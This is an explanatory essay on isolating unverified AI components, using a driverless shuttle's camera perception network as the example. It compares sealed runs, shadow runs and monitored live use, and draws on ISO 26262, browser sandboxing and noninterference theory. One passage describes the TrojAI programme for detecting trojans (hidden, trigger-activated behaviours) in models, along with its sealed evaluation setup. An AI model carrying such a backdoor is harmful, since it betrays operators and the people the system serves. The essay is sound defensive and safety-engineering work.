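# Sandboxing Individual AI Components in Emulated Environments

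## What it means to run one AI component in an emulated copy of its system

Sandboxing an individual AI component means running one part of a larger system by itself, in an environment that limits what the part can reach and imitates the system around it. An AI component is a part whose behaviour comes from a trained model, such as a neural network that interprets camera images or an agent built on a language model. Engineers cannot read such a model line by line as they would an ordinary program, and they often have to decide what to do with the component while it is still unverified, meaning that nobody has yet shown that it meets its requirements to the level its use demands. The sandbox lets them observe the component running without its failures affecting anything else.

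The practice combines sandboxing and emulation, each of which can be used without the other. A sandbox is an environment that restricts what the software inside it can reach or change. An emulated copy reproduces the functions of a system's hardware and software, so that a component can run as if it were in the real system.

### The shuttle and some computing terms

One example is a small driverless shuttle bus that carries passengers around a campus and crosses a bridge on its route. Its camera perception component, a neural network, turns each image into a list of objects, such as a cyclist twelve metres ahead or a parked van on the left. A route planner uses the list to choose a path and a speed, and a brake controller converts the planner's commands to slow down into brake pressure. The planner and the brake controller are conventional software that engineers have verified. The perception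 component is unverified, perhaps because the operator bought it from another firm and has only the supplier's test results.

A component is a part of the system with a defined job and defined connections to the other parts. Its execution environment is everything it needs to run and everything it can access while running: processor, memory, operating system, files, network connections, and incoming data. A process is a running program with its own region of memory, which the operating system keeps separate from the memory of other programs.

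A container packs a program together with the files and settings it depends on, and gives it its own view of the machine's files and network. Containers on one machine still share the core of a single operating system, so a flaw in that core can expose all of them. A virtual machine has its own operating system. *Guide to Security for Full Virtualization Technologies* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Hoffman, 2011), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as running operating systems and their applications on virtual hardware. The hypervisor is the software that divides the physical machine in this way. According to NIST's glossary entry for *hypervisor*, it manages the guest operating systems and controls the flow of instructions between them and the hardware.

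An emulator reproduces the functions of one machine on a different one, so the shuttle's software can run unchanged on an office server with a different type of processor. One definition in NIST's *Virtualization* entry covers "emulation or abstraction of hardware resources". Grouping the two is reasonable for general computing, but the difference matters for a vehicle, because a virtual machine on a fast server may run the perception component well and still differ greatly from the shuttle's onboard computer.

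Besides an emulated processor, an emulated copy of the shuttle would need copies of the planner and the brake controller, the same message formats between them, and a stand-in for the brakes. When the perception component reports a cyclist, the copied planner requests a lower speed and the copied brake controller computes a pressure for the stand-in, so no real brake moves.

### The "ethical sandbox" pattern

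The best-known statement of this idea as a design rule for AI systems comes from Data61, the data and digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) collects design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems in software engineering, from 205 academic items and 69 items of industry and government material. The catalogue includes this idea as a pattern, which is called "ethical sandbox" in the version ACM Computing Surveys published as *RAI Pattern Catalogue* (2024).

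Because AI systems can do serious harm, Lu and colleagues consider it risky to run a whole system in one execution environment. They propose running one AI component, such as an unverified visual perception component, apart from every other component, AI or not. Its environment has no access to the rest of the system and "duplicates all the hardware and software functionality of an AI system". The component can then run without affecting the other components or the system's output, and developers can learn how it works and whether it behaves responsibly before they deploy it widely.

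The environment comes with two controls. Developers should set an "ethical margin", or tolerable violation probability, which is the maximum tolerable probability of violating the ethical requirements. For the shuttle, the requirement might be to keep clear of pedestrians. Developers can also add a watchdog, a timer that limits how long the component executes. Lu and colleagues give the example of a perception component that is active for only five minutes, on bridges built especially for autonomous vehicles.

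(The catalogue also contains a "regulatory sandbox", which shares little with this pattern beyond the word. There a government lets companies try products in the real market under relaxed rules, for a limited time and on a small scale.)

*Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2022), an earlier paper by the same authors, described the pattern differently, in three sentences: run the AI component separately, for example when it comes from an untrusted third party; define the margin; and use a watchdog to limit execution time. It didn't mention emulation or bridges. It listed two drawbacks, a performance penalty and the difficulty of applying the pattern to ethical risks that are hard to measure. Later that year, *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) added a "self-contained emulation execution environment" and the example of ten minutes on roads designed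 for autonomous vehicles.

The changes from ten minutes to five and from roads to bridges are probably insignificant, since neither text derives its figure. Two other changes matter.

*Responsible-AI-by-Design* describes the sandbox as "physically" separating AI components from non-AI components, while the catalogue describes it as separating one AI component from all others. If the shuttle's operator replaced the conventional planner with a trained one, the planner and perception could share a sandbox under the 2022 wording but not under the catalogue's. In a shared sandbox, a fault in one could disrupt the other.

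The environment also duplicates different things in the two texts: the functionality of the AI component in the 2022 text, and that of the AI system in the catalogue. With only the component duplicated, the perception component produces lists of objects that no planner reads. Engineers can score those lists for accuracy, but they need a copy of the system to see that the planner alternately brakes and accelerates when a cyclist keeps disappearing from the list and reappearing.

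### Why the bridge does not fit the sandbox

The catalogue's pattern is inconsistent, and rewording the example would not fix it. A component with no access to the system cannot also help steer a shuttle across a real bridge. If the perception component is isolated, its mistakes on the bridge cannot harm anyone, so limiting the run to five minutes does not make passengers safer. If the limit does reduce their risk, the component's output must be reaching the brakes, which contradicts the claim that it runs without affecting the system's output.

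On a charitable reading, the component may only watch the bridge through the shuttle's cameras, with nothing acting on its reports. That would be sensible, but the watchdog would then do almost nothing for safety. The arrangement would also need a live connection from the real cameras into an environment that is supposed to be separate from the rest of the system.

The trouble likely originates in the work that Lu and colleagues cite for the pattern, a two-page 2021 workshop paper by Abolfazl Lavaei, Bingzhuo Zhong, Marco Caccamo and Majid Zamani. It describes the "Safe-visor" architecture, in which a supervisor checks each command from an unverified controller and substitutes a safe one when necessary. The controller is in live use throughout. In a longer treatment of the same architecture, *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical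 Systems*, Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) write that an untrusted controller can act on the physical system only "through a tightly-monitored interface", which means it still has access to that system.

Members of the group had already drawn this distinction in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2021). They explain that a sandbox in computer security provides a testing environment for untrusted components, whereas their architecture constrains a controller while the controller runs the machine. They too use the phrase "maximal tolerable probability" for the chance of reaching an unsafe state that the operator is willing to accept in exchange for the controller's abilities. Their supervisor rejects any command whose estimated risk exceeds that number. In a sealed environment no passenger is at risk, so the number can only serve as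 a pass mark for a test.

The catalogue takes the idea of isolation from the testing environment, and the ideas of a margin and perhaps a bridge from live control. Both approaches are good, but an engineer who treats them as one could conclude that a component is harmless because it is "in the sandbox", even while it is controlling the live system.

### Three arrangements

People who talk about sandboxing an AI component usually mean one of three arrangements. These are best distinguished by where the component's inputs come from and where its outputs go.

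| | Inputs | Who uses the output | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed run | Recorded or artificial | Engineers, and the copied components inside the emulated copy | A breach of the isolation; leaked recordings; false confidence after a good result |
| Shadow run | Live, from the real system | Nobody during operation; engineers read the record later | Disturbance of the live system through the input connection or shared hardware; useful outputs go unused |
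| Monitored live use | Live | The real system, after a trusted check that can replace the output | Errors that the check accepts; a faulty check or fallback |

In a sealed run, the component works in the emulated copy and nothing in the real system uses its output. The inputs may be real recordings from the shuttle's cameras, but a recording does not change in response to the component's output. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes tests on stored sensor data with no vehicle involved, on recorded messages replayed on the vehicle's own hardware, and on live sensor streams in the real vehicle. Replaying messages on the vehicle's hardware shows whether the software keeps up in real time, which testing on stored data alone cannot show, but both tests still use recorded images.

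A shadow run gives the component live inputs from the real system but only records its output. On the shuttle, the new perception component would receive every camera image during normal service, while the planner would keep using the old component. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical book, places this step after offline evaluation, simulator tests and replay, and before any limited release. Teams do this because earlier tests miss problems. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites an interview study by Shankar and colleagues whose title quotes a practitioner as saying "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production".

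*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents an upgrade procedure for a robot arm's skills, with an isolated evaluation, then a shadow deployment, then conditional activation. In six rounds of upgrades with fifteen random seeds, the shadow stage revealed 40% of upgrade regressions that the isolated evaluation alone had not shown. A component can therefore pass in isolation and then fail on the inputs that the running system produces. The robot and its "live" inputs were both simulated, so the percentage is weak evidence about shuttles.

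Medicine has the clearest real examples, usually called "silent" deployments. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, researchers ran a length-of-stay prediction model on 1,052 admissions over six months. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that they stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them, partly to avoid changing clinical decisions. If doctors could see the predictions, or if a safety driver on the shuttle could see the new component's warnings, the run would no longer be a shadow run, because the output could affect the real system through that person.

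When a component's outputs are correct, leaving them unused can deprive people of help. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a year-long shadow run of a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness. Of these, 22 went on to use homelessness services and 78 did not during the year. A shadow run lets operators discover such errors before they spend money on the wrong households. But acting on the list would have brought help to 17 people whom the existing process missed, and they went without it during the run.

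A shadow run also can't show the effects of acting on the new perception component's output, because the shuttle still drives on the old component's output. Suppose the new component mistakes a plastic bag for a child. In a shadow run, the log shows one false object and the shuttle keeps moving. Had the component been in use, the shuttle would have braked hard, and a passenger might have fallen. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) makes the general point that a perception system tested without feedback observes the scene without influencing it. Pathology has the same limit. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, silent deployment can assess accuracy on incoming cases, delay and technical reliability, but it cannot directly establish whether the tool saves pathologists time, because none of them is using it.

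In monitored live use, the component's output acts on the real system, but only after a trusted check that can replace it. On the shuttle, the check might sit in front of the brake controller and hand over to a simpler, verified fallback controller whenever the planner's request looks dangerous. Passengers are now exposed to whatever the check lets through. Some of this exposure is by design, since a tolerable violation probability above zero permits some violations, but some may be an oversight. If the check uses the same list of objects as the planner, it can't account for a pedestrian missing from that list, and the dangerous request looks safe. In this respect, a perception component is harder to supervise than the controllers Zhong and colleagues had in mind, whose commands a supervisor can compare with a separate model of the machine.

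These names are not standard. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found widely varying terminology for silent trials in healthcare and no formal guidance on how to run them. Qin's "gated activation" resembles monitored live use, but the gate is a single check on whether a new version may take control, and monitoring afterwards can bring the old version back. Rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases in which behaviour drifted after activation, but it happens after at least some of the drift, whereas a check on every output would act before the harm.

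### Hard cases

Suppose an engineer runs the perception component in a container with a memory limit and its own files, but leaves the network open. The container is a sandbox because it restricts the component, but whether the run is sealed depends on what the component can reach over the network. If it can send messages to the live planner, it is in live use without any check. If it can receive camera images but send output only to a log, it is in a shadow run. It might also have no route to the shuttle but an open connection to the internet. The run could then meet the definition of sealed, because nothing in the real system uses the output, even while the component damages outside computers. The catalogue's condition, no access to the rest of the AI system, has the same gap. The gap hardly matters for a network that labels images, but it matters a great deal for a component that can write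 and execute code, which has to be sealed off from the outside world too.

A staging server is a copy of a system on which developers test changes before release. Many look exactly like an emulated copy, but some can still affect the live system. Suppose the shuttle's staging server shares the production database that holds the route map. During a test, the perception component mistakes a shadow on the bridge for an obstacle and marks the bridge as closed. The live planner reads the same map and sends every shuttle the long way round, even though nobody connected the component to the planner. Making the database read-only for the staging server would turn this into a shadow run, though heavy queries could still slow the live system down. Giving the staging server a snapshot of the database, with no connection to the original, would make it a sealed run.

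A simulator with no isolation has the opposite fault. If an engineer runs the perception component in a detailed driving simulator on an office laptop, as an ordinary process with the engineer's own permissions, the component can read the engineer's files and reach the company network, however realistic the simulated streets and weather are. No shuttle is in danger, and this may be acceptable for a model that the company trained itself, but the unverified component from an outside supplier would be running in an emulated copy without a sandbox. Two products that Lu and colleagues name as examples of their pattern seem to emphasise isolation over emulation. They describe Fastcase AI Sandbox as a secure platform for uploading and analysing data, and another product, AI Sandbox, as an execution service that programs can call. Neither description includes a copy of the system that the component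 will later join.

Limited releases are also easy to mistake for sandboxing. In a canary release, operators send a small share of real traffic through the new version, say one shuttle out of twenty. This exposes fewer people to the component but doesn't restrict what it can do on that shuttle. The release falls outside all three arrangements unless the component's output is checked before it reaches the brakes.

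It is harder to say whether a human supervisor counts as monitored live use. Baidu's autonomous minibus, mentioned in the catalogue, requires a staff member on board to supervise the driving, and it switches to manual mode when that person brakes. The supervisor can replace the system's output, but only after the bus has started to act on it. Monitored live use in the strict sense would stop an unsafe command before it took effect. The delay while the supervisor reacts may matter little for a slow bus on an empty road, but it matters at a crossing when a child steps off the kerb.

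## The argument for isolating a component that has not been verified

Running the shuttle's perception component in an emulated copy costs money, and it keeps a component that may be better than the old one off the road. The argument for doing it anyway, which Lu and colleagues only sketch, runs as follows:

1. Nobody can verify the component in advance to the level that the stakes demand.
2. In a shared environment, its failure can spread to parts that engineers have verified.
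3. A separate environment stops the spread.
4. The component's behaviour in the emulated copy shows how it would behave in the real system.
5. So the component should run in the copy first, and the operator should release it only on the evidence from there.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that the copy is the safest place for a first run, but releasing the component based on evidence gathered there also requires premise 4. An operator who accepts the first three premises and rejects the fourth can run the component harmlessly in the copy but will learn little there about real streets.

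The argument can also seem to contradict itself, because premise 1 denies that tests can show the component is good enough, yet the conclusion relies on a test. It avoids this problem if the test only has to justify a modest next step, such as a shadow run or monitored live use. A sealed run can expose faults, and enough hours without a failure put some upper limit on the failure rate, which may be enough to justify that step. Treating a clean run as full verification would contradict premise 1.

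Premises 1 and 2 have good evidence, but premises 3 and 4 need to be tested for each system, because isolation can leak and a copy can differ from the original. Meeting one of these two premises also makes the other harder to meet. On the real shuttle, the perception component may slow down while the planner is using the same processor. An environment that excludes the real planner also excludes this delay, unless engineers deliberately reproduce it.

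### Why learned components resist verification

To verify the brake controller, engineers write down what it must do, check the code against that document, and test the result. They might require the controller to respond to a deceleration request with the right pressure within a tenth of a second, and a reviewer can trace that requirement to particular lines of code.

The perception component is hard to verify, first because it is hard to specify. According to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, and it is unclear how anyone would formally specify that an image contains a car. This specification always has gaps because developers can't collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the network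 responding sensibly to inputs between its examples. If the training images show cyclists at noon and at night, the operator has to rely on the network to recognise one at dusk as well.

Code review fails for neural networks because their behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical parameters. The program that runs a network can be short and readable, but the National Academies consider it impossible to inspect the parameters for errors and gaps in coverage. They mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. The code contained no reference to snow, and relying on it would have raised the system's score in a test on similar photographs.

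Engineers cannot test every image that the shuttle's cameras could produce. Even a 100-by-100-pixel image, with each pixel either black or white, can take 2^10,000 forms, more than 10^3,000, and the cameras produce far larger images in colour. Engineers therefore have to test a sample, and they need some reason to think it covers the conditions on the route. Coverage is hard even to define for images, because every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel. Training makes this worse by favouring common cases over rare ones, such as a child behind a parked van.

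The best image classifier cited in the National Academies report labels 97.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark. Its 3% error rate is thirty million times the 10^−9 commonly required of safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose, because engineers usually state failure rates per hour of operation, and one mislabeled frame rarely causes a collision when another follows a fraction of a second later. The report also covers only what was known at the end of 2024. Even if these caveats reduced the gap a thousandfold, the classifier's error rate would still be thirty thousand times the requirement.

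Certifying the surrounding equipment doesn't verify the AI component either. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer et al., 2025) explains that ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional-safety standard, governs the hardware and software on which a model runs but does not address failures caused by inadequate training data. A supplier could truthfully certify the shuttle's onboard computer under that standard without verifying the network it runs.

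Premise 1 depends on the stakes. If the same network only counted waiting passengers for the timetable office, 97% might be enough, and the argument for isolating it would be much weaker.

### How a memory fault reaches the brakes

Suppose the shuttle's engineers put the perception software and the route planner in one process so the two can share images without copying them. The perception software includes a neural network and an image decoder, which is an ordinary library that turns compressed camera data into pixels.

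A damaged image arrives with too small a height in its header. The decoder reserves memory for that height and then writes more rows of pixels than the memory can hold. The extra rows overwrite the planner's settings, which are stored next to the reserved memory. One of these settings is the distance at which the planner must start braking for an obstacle, normally fifteen metres. The extra rows come from a dark part of the image and consist of zeros, so the distance becomes zero.

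The network then correctly reports a cyclist twelve metres ahead. The planner compares twelve with zero and sends no request to slow down, so the brake controller applies no pressure. Both components are running exactly the code that engineers verified, but the engineers assumed that the settings would stay as they had left them.

A similar fault could crash the whole process, including the planner. The outcome would then depend on whether the brake controller applies the brakes when it stops receiving messages.

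*FreePart* (Ahad, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks on an open-source drone program that follows an object by camera. The program loads images with a function from OpenCV, a widely used computer-vision library, that had known flaws. An attacker could exploit them to crash the whole program, making the drone fall, or to change the speed setting from 0.3 to −0.3, making the drone fly away from the object. Once image loading ran in its own process, the crash ended only that process, and the attacker could no longer reach the speed setting. An accidental fault could cause the same harm, although it is less likely to hit such a damaging spot.

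Two conditions limit what the trace proves. Premise 2 holds only as far as the parts actually share something. If the brake controller has its own computer, the decoder can't overwrite its memory, though it can still cause missing or wrong requests. (Memory is only one route, since components can also disturb each other through timing and communication.)

The trace also concerns a software fault that did not involve the network. If the network fails to detect the cyclist, it sends the planner a well-formed list with the cyclist missing, through the proper connection, and separating their memory does not prevent this. A sealed run blocks both kinds of failure because nothing in the real system reads the list. In live use, isolation stops only the software faults, and nearly all the evidence from ordinary software is about those.

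### Evidence from browsers and image-processing software

Web browsers carry the same kind of risk as the shuttle. They pass untrusted data to complicated code that sits close to things worth protecting. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes how the browser underlying Google Chrome separates that code from what needs protecting. A sandboxed rendering engine turns web pages into pictures. A second module, the browser kernel, handles files, the network and the screen, and the engine must request anything it needs from the kernel.

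To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues worked out where all 129 security flaws that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari patched between July 2007 and July 2008 would have occurred in Chromium's design. They placed 87 in the rendering engine. Of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run arbitrary code, the most serious kind, 38 (about 70%) would have been inside the sandbox. Another 11 would have been in the browser kernel, and more sandboxing would not have helped with 8 of those, because the fault lay in requests that the browser must eventually make to the operating system. The main overhead they describe is one extra copy of the picture in video memory.

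This is a thought experiment by people who worked on the browser, and it assumes that the sandbox works. They also report a real case in which they learned, after building the sandbox, that a flaw in the rendering engine let a malicious page request files from the user's disk. The browser kernel blocked those requests but kept fetching material from other websites for the same page, because rendering engines are allowed to do that. An isolated component can therefore still misuse the access it is given.

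Finer isolation is possible with modest overhead. In *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) built a framework called RLBox and used it to sandbox six libraries in Firefox's rendering engine that handle images, video, sound and compressed data. They compared adding checks to a library's compiled code, which keep it within its own region of memory, with putting the library in a separate process. On eleven websites, pages took 3% longer to load with the added checks and 13% longer with separate processes. Peak memory use rose by 25% with the checks and 18% with separate processes, but only while content was loading.

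The shuttle's engineers should not assume the 3% applies to them, because decoding pictures is a small part of loading a page, whereas the perception component decodes them all day. With the added checks, decoding took 23 to 32% longer for most JPEG images. It took about 80% longer for heavily compressed ones, but the difference was under 1.5 milliseconds per image, which a slow vehicle can probably tolerate.

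Narayan and colleagues measured the overhead of sandboxing much more than the protection it provides. Their security claim depends on Firefox checking everything a sandboxed library returns. An unchecked byte count, for example, could make the browser read past the end of its data. They made numerous mistakes of this kind themselves and found many of them only after building a tool to detect them. Firefox's developers have nevertheless put the method into the released browser, starting with a font-shaping library.

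FreePart comes closest to the shuttle, because it partitions the frameworks that machine-learning software runs on, including OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow. It sorts each framework's functions into four groups, for loading, processing, displaying and storing data, and runs each group in a separate process that can make only the operating-system requests it needs. The application and its important settings stay in a fifth process. Ahad and colleagues tested FreePart on 23 open-source applications with attacks built from 18 published vulnerabilities, and it stopped every attack. The programs ran 3.68% slower on average. They attribute this small slowdown largely to keeping functions that depend on each other in the same process. FreePart also copies data between processes only when a process uses it, and without that measure the slowdown was 9.7%.

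The perfect score is weaker evidence because the researchers assembled the attacks themselves, but the vulnerabilities were real ones in widely used software. The more important limit is that Ahad and colleagues exclude images designed to fool a model and accept that an attacker inside the processing partition can spoil the result being computed there. On the shuttle, this kind of partitioning would protect the planner's settings from the image decoder but would not make the list of objects more accurate.

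The US government has used stronger separation for AI software it did not fully trust. Its TrojAI programme, run by the intelligence community's research agency IARPA, looked for ways to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and activated only by a particular trigger. Research teams submitted detection programs, and NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the submissions as "somewhat untrusted code on government systems". Each one ran in a container inside a virtual machine with its own processor cores, memory and graphics processor. The virtual machine had no outside connection during the run, and the host collected the results afterwards.

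NIST sealed the run but didn't emulate a surrounding system, because it was scoring detectors and had no larger system to imitate. The example shows that a government laboratory found such isolation practical for years of routine evaluation. Unlike the browser and FreePart studies, it doesn't include an estimate of how many attacks the isolation would stop.

### Three alternatives to isolating the component

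One objection is that engineers should verify the component instead, and for some learned components they should. Scholz and colleagues use the example of a network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages. Its inputs are a few numbers, and its main requirement, that the estimated angle lie within a stated tolerance of the true one, is easy to write down. A component like that may not satisfy premise 1.

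Camera perception is much harder to verify. Researchers can prove, for small networks, that slight changes to an image's pixels will not change the label the network assigns. But the National Academies judge these methods to be orders of magnitude short of handling current perception models. The leading methods split the problem into cases, and the computation required grows exponentially with the depth of splitting. Research competitions therefore test them on small image collections, such as the MNIST handwritten digits.

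Faster verification methods would help with larger networks, but engineers would still need to specify a property to prove. Fog on the bridge changes the whole image in ways that a simple limit on pixel changes can't describe. One line of research trains a second model to generate such changes and then verifies the network against them, so the proof's value depends on how accurately the second model reproduces fog. Engineers can still prove what they can about the perception component and run it in the emulated environment to investigate the rest.

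A second alternative is to put the whole system in one sandbox, which avoids having to decide where one component ends and the next begins. This protects the outside world but leaves the components exposed to each other. Firefox's developers had been moving towards a single shared sandbox for media libraries. Narayan and colleagues object that such a sandbox is only as secure as its weakest library, and that an attacker who breaks into that library gains the powers of the most capable one. If all the shuttle's software ran in one sandbox, the damaged image would still wipe out the planner's braking distance. Nobody would be hurt, but the engineers might spend a week looking for the fault in the planner.

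A large sandbox also has to apply the same restrictions to everything inside it. Barth and colleagues describe a product that ran Firefox inside a virtual machine, which kept attackers away from the user's files but also kept the user from uploading a photograph. The sensible arrangement for the shuttle is to put the perception component in its own compartment inside a sandboxed copy of the whole system. Adding more compartments can increase overhead, however. When Ahad and colleagues split one program's functions into five partitions rather than four, the average overhead rose by a factor of about 1.4, because some of the new divisions separated functions that constantly share data.

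The third alternative, running the component on recorded images and comparing its lists with the correct answers, is the most serious competitor because it takes much less work than copying the planner and the brakes. It works for measuring how often the network misses a cyclist, and an emulated copy adds little there. The copy is useful for finding failures that appear only when other parts respond, such as the car alternately braking and accelerating when a cyclist repeatedly disappears from the list and reappears.

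Emulated environments are no better than recorded data at ensuring that tests cover the conditions that matter, though advocates of emulation sometimes claim they are. The National Academies point out that test results are valid only if the test data include the important ways in which real conditions vary, and that nobody can check this before deployment. Trojans are hard to find with either method because they stay dormant in normal testing, and engineers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to include it. This objection therefore partly succeeds. The operator should use recorded data first and pay for an emulated copy only to answer questions that recordings cannot.

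However, testing on recordings does not remove the need for isolation. The shuttle's operator has only the supplier's test results. TrojAI's organisers rejected a similar arrangement, in which research teams would have tested their own programs on their own machines. It would have been simpler, but it would have let people intervene by hand and leaked information about the test data. If the operator withholds its recordings for the same reasons, it has to run the supplier's software on its own machines, so it needs a sandbox even for a test without emulation.

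### What isolation costs

The five-step argument doesn't account for the drawbacks of isolation, so it needs a further premise that the harm avoided outweighs them. Whether it does will depend on the system.

One drawback of isolation is the hardware it requires. Each of TrojAI's virtual machines had ten processor cores, 128 gigabytes of memory, a four-terabyte drive and a graphics processor to itself. The original server held six of these graphics processors, and NIST set up two machines for quick trials and four for full evaluations. Dedicated hardware keeps runs from disturbing one another, but it sits idle when no run needs it.

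The delays mainly slowed debugging. A TrojAI team whose program failed to start had to upload a new version, wait for a check that ran about every ten minutes, and then wait for the next update to see what had gone wrong. NIST added the trial machines, with a small set of models and a short time limit, to speed up debugging. For the shuttle, losing a few hours matters less than the weeks in which passengers ride with the old perception component, if the new one is safer.

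Engineering time depends heavily on the tools available. With RLBox, isolating a library in Firefox took a little over two days and about 180 lines of code on average. The hardest part was writing the checks on returned data, because the programmer has to know what a sensible value looks like. The six libraries needed checks in 100 places, which 35 short functions covered. The slowdown can be much larger than in Firefox. When Narayan and colleagues isolated a text-formatting library in the Apache web server, the work took one person a day, but the server handled 27% fewer requests per second.

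All of these figures exclude the emulated copy, which the shuttle's engineers would have to build and then update whenever the real vehicle changes. An operator who replaces the perception component every few months can spread that expense over many runs, while one who buys a single component and keeps it for ten years pays all of it for one decision.

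## How components interfere with each other and what isolation prevents

The argument for isolating the perception component was based on the assumptions that failures can spread in a shared environment and that a separate environment stops them. Safety engineers call this spread interference. *A question about ISO26262* (Haworth, 2017) quotes the road-vehicle standard, which defines freedom from interference as the absence of "cascading failures" between elements that could violate a safety requirement. A cascading failure occurs when the failure of one element makes another element of the same system fail.

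Developers need freedom from interference when they put software of different importance on one computer. ISO 26262 grades parts by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), developers must build all components that share a control unit to the highest level among them, unless they place the components in separate partitions and ensure freedom from interference. The shuttle's brake controller would probably have a high level. The perception component would then have to meet that level too, and nobody can show that it does, so the engineers have to establish freedom from interference if the two are to share a computer.

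### The three kinds of interference in ISO 26262

The standard's examples of faults that cause interference concern memory, timing and execution, and the exchange of information, according to AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that maintains a common software architecture.

Memory faults include corrupted contents, access to another component's memory, and inconsistent reads, in which one program reads data while another is still changing it. The damaged image that erased the planner's braking distance was a memory fault. Inconsistent reads are harder to notice. Suppose the planner reads the object list while the perception component is halfway through replacing it. The planner gets the label "cyclist" from the new list and a distance of thirty metres from the old list's entry for a parked van. It then places a cyclist who is twelve metres ahead at thirty metres.

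Timing and execution faults include blocked programs, wrongly allocated processor time, and deadlocks. If the perception component and the planner take turns on one processor core, a street full of pedestrians may keep the perception component busy so long that the planner requests braking too late. In a deadlock, neither component would finish. The perception component might lock the route map while waiting for a position from the planner, which is waiting for the map.

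The third group has ten faults, including lost, repeated, delayed and corrupted messages. A faulty perception component might send the same list thousands of times a second. Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems* calls this "babbling". If the planner's request to slow down has to cross the same network, it may arrive after the shuttle should have started braking. Isolation does not prevent a component from sending a wrong output through a permitted interface, such as a list that arrives intact and on time but omits the cyclist.

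*On the Application of ISO 26262* names a countermeasure for each type of interference. A memory protection unit blocks access across partitions, a central watchdog preserves the order and duration of tasks, and end-to-end protection secures messages between control units. Each of these countermeasures has gaps. For example, AUTOSAR's deadline supervision measures the time between two checkpoints in a program only once the program reaches the second. If the perception component hangs between them, deadline supervision never detects the hang, so engineers need another check that the component is still running.

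### Partitions as good as separate computers

Aviation has a stricter ideal for isolation. Airliners traditionally had a separate computer for each function, such as the autopilot or the autothrottle, so a fault in one had few ways to reach the others. When manufacturers began moving several functions onto shared computers, *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) proposed a "Gold Standard" for them. Under this standard, a partitioned computer should contain faults as well as an idealised system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and dedicated lines carry all communication between partitions.

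Rushby distinguishes spatial from temporal partitioning. Under spatial partitioning, software in one partition cannot change another's code or private data, or command its devices. Under temporal partitioning, it cannot affect the service another partition gets from shared resources, including the speed of that service. Temporal partitioning therefore requires that the brake controller have both a reserved share of processor time and memory that responds as quickly as it would if the perception component were switched off.

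Developers cannot test software on an imaginary machine, so Rushby also gives a more practical version, which requires that software in one partition not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another. If that holds, engineers can test the brake controller with the other partitions empty, or filled with simple stand-ins, and expect the same behaviour on the road. Rushby concedes that this version needs further work for partitions that are supposed to communicate, which include almost all of the shuttle's.

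Partitions are needed even when every component has been verified. A brief buffer overflow can damage another function's data without disturbing the function that caused it, so the faulty function may still pass its tests. Rushby cites the Phobos I spacecraft, which was lost after a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. His ideal deliberately covers only the extra danger that sharing creates, so a processor that burns out still disables all its partitions.

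### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer put a similar idea into mathematical form in 1982. They were concerned with security, where the aim is to stop information from flowing between users. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates their definition for a machine that handles one action at a time. Each action *a* belongs to a domain, written dom(*a*), which on the shuttle would be a component. A policy states which components may interfere with which. The definition then uses three functions:

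- run(*s*, α) is the state that the machine reaches from state *s* after the sequence of actions α.
- output(*s*, *a*) is the answer that the machine returns to action *a* in state *s*.
- purge(α, *v*) is the sequence α without the actions of any component that the policy forbids to interfere with component *v*.

With *s*₀ as the starting state, the machine satisfies the policy if, for every sequence α and every action *a*,

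output(run(*s*₀, α), *a*) = output(run(*s*₀, purge(α, dom(*a*))), *a*).

In words, every component gets the answers that it would have got if the forbidden components had never acted.

Suppose a machine has two components, perception and the brake controller, and a policy that forbids perception to interfere with the brakes. The components share a pool of ten memory blocks, and either can request one. Let α be ten requests from perception, and let *a* be a request from the brake controller. After α the pool is empty, so the machine returns "refused" for *a*. Purging α removes all of perception's requests, so the pool is still full and the machine returns "granted". The results differ, so perception has interfered with the brakes without accessing their memory.

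Now suppose the engineers reserve eight blocks for perception and two for the brake controller. The answer the brake controller gets then depends only on how many blocks it already holds. Purging perception's requests from any sequence doesn't change that number, so the brake controller gets the same answer with or without them.

Engineers can't check infinitely many sequences, but Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem" lets them check three conditions on single steps instead. In the example, the engineers define the brake controller's view as the number of blocks it holds. They have to show that the machine's answers to the controller depend only on this view, that two states with the same view still have the same view after the same action, and that no action by perception changes the view. With reserved blocks, all three conditions hold.

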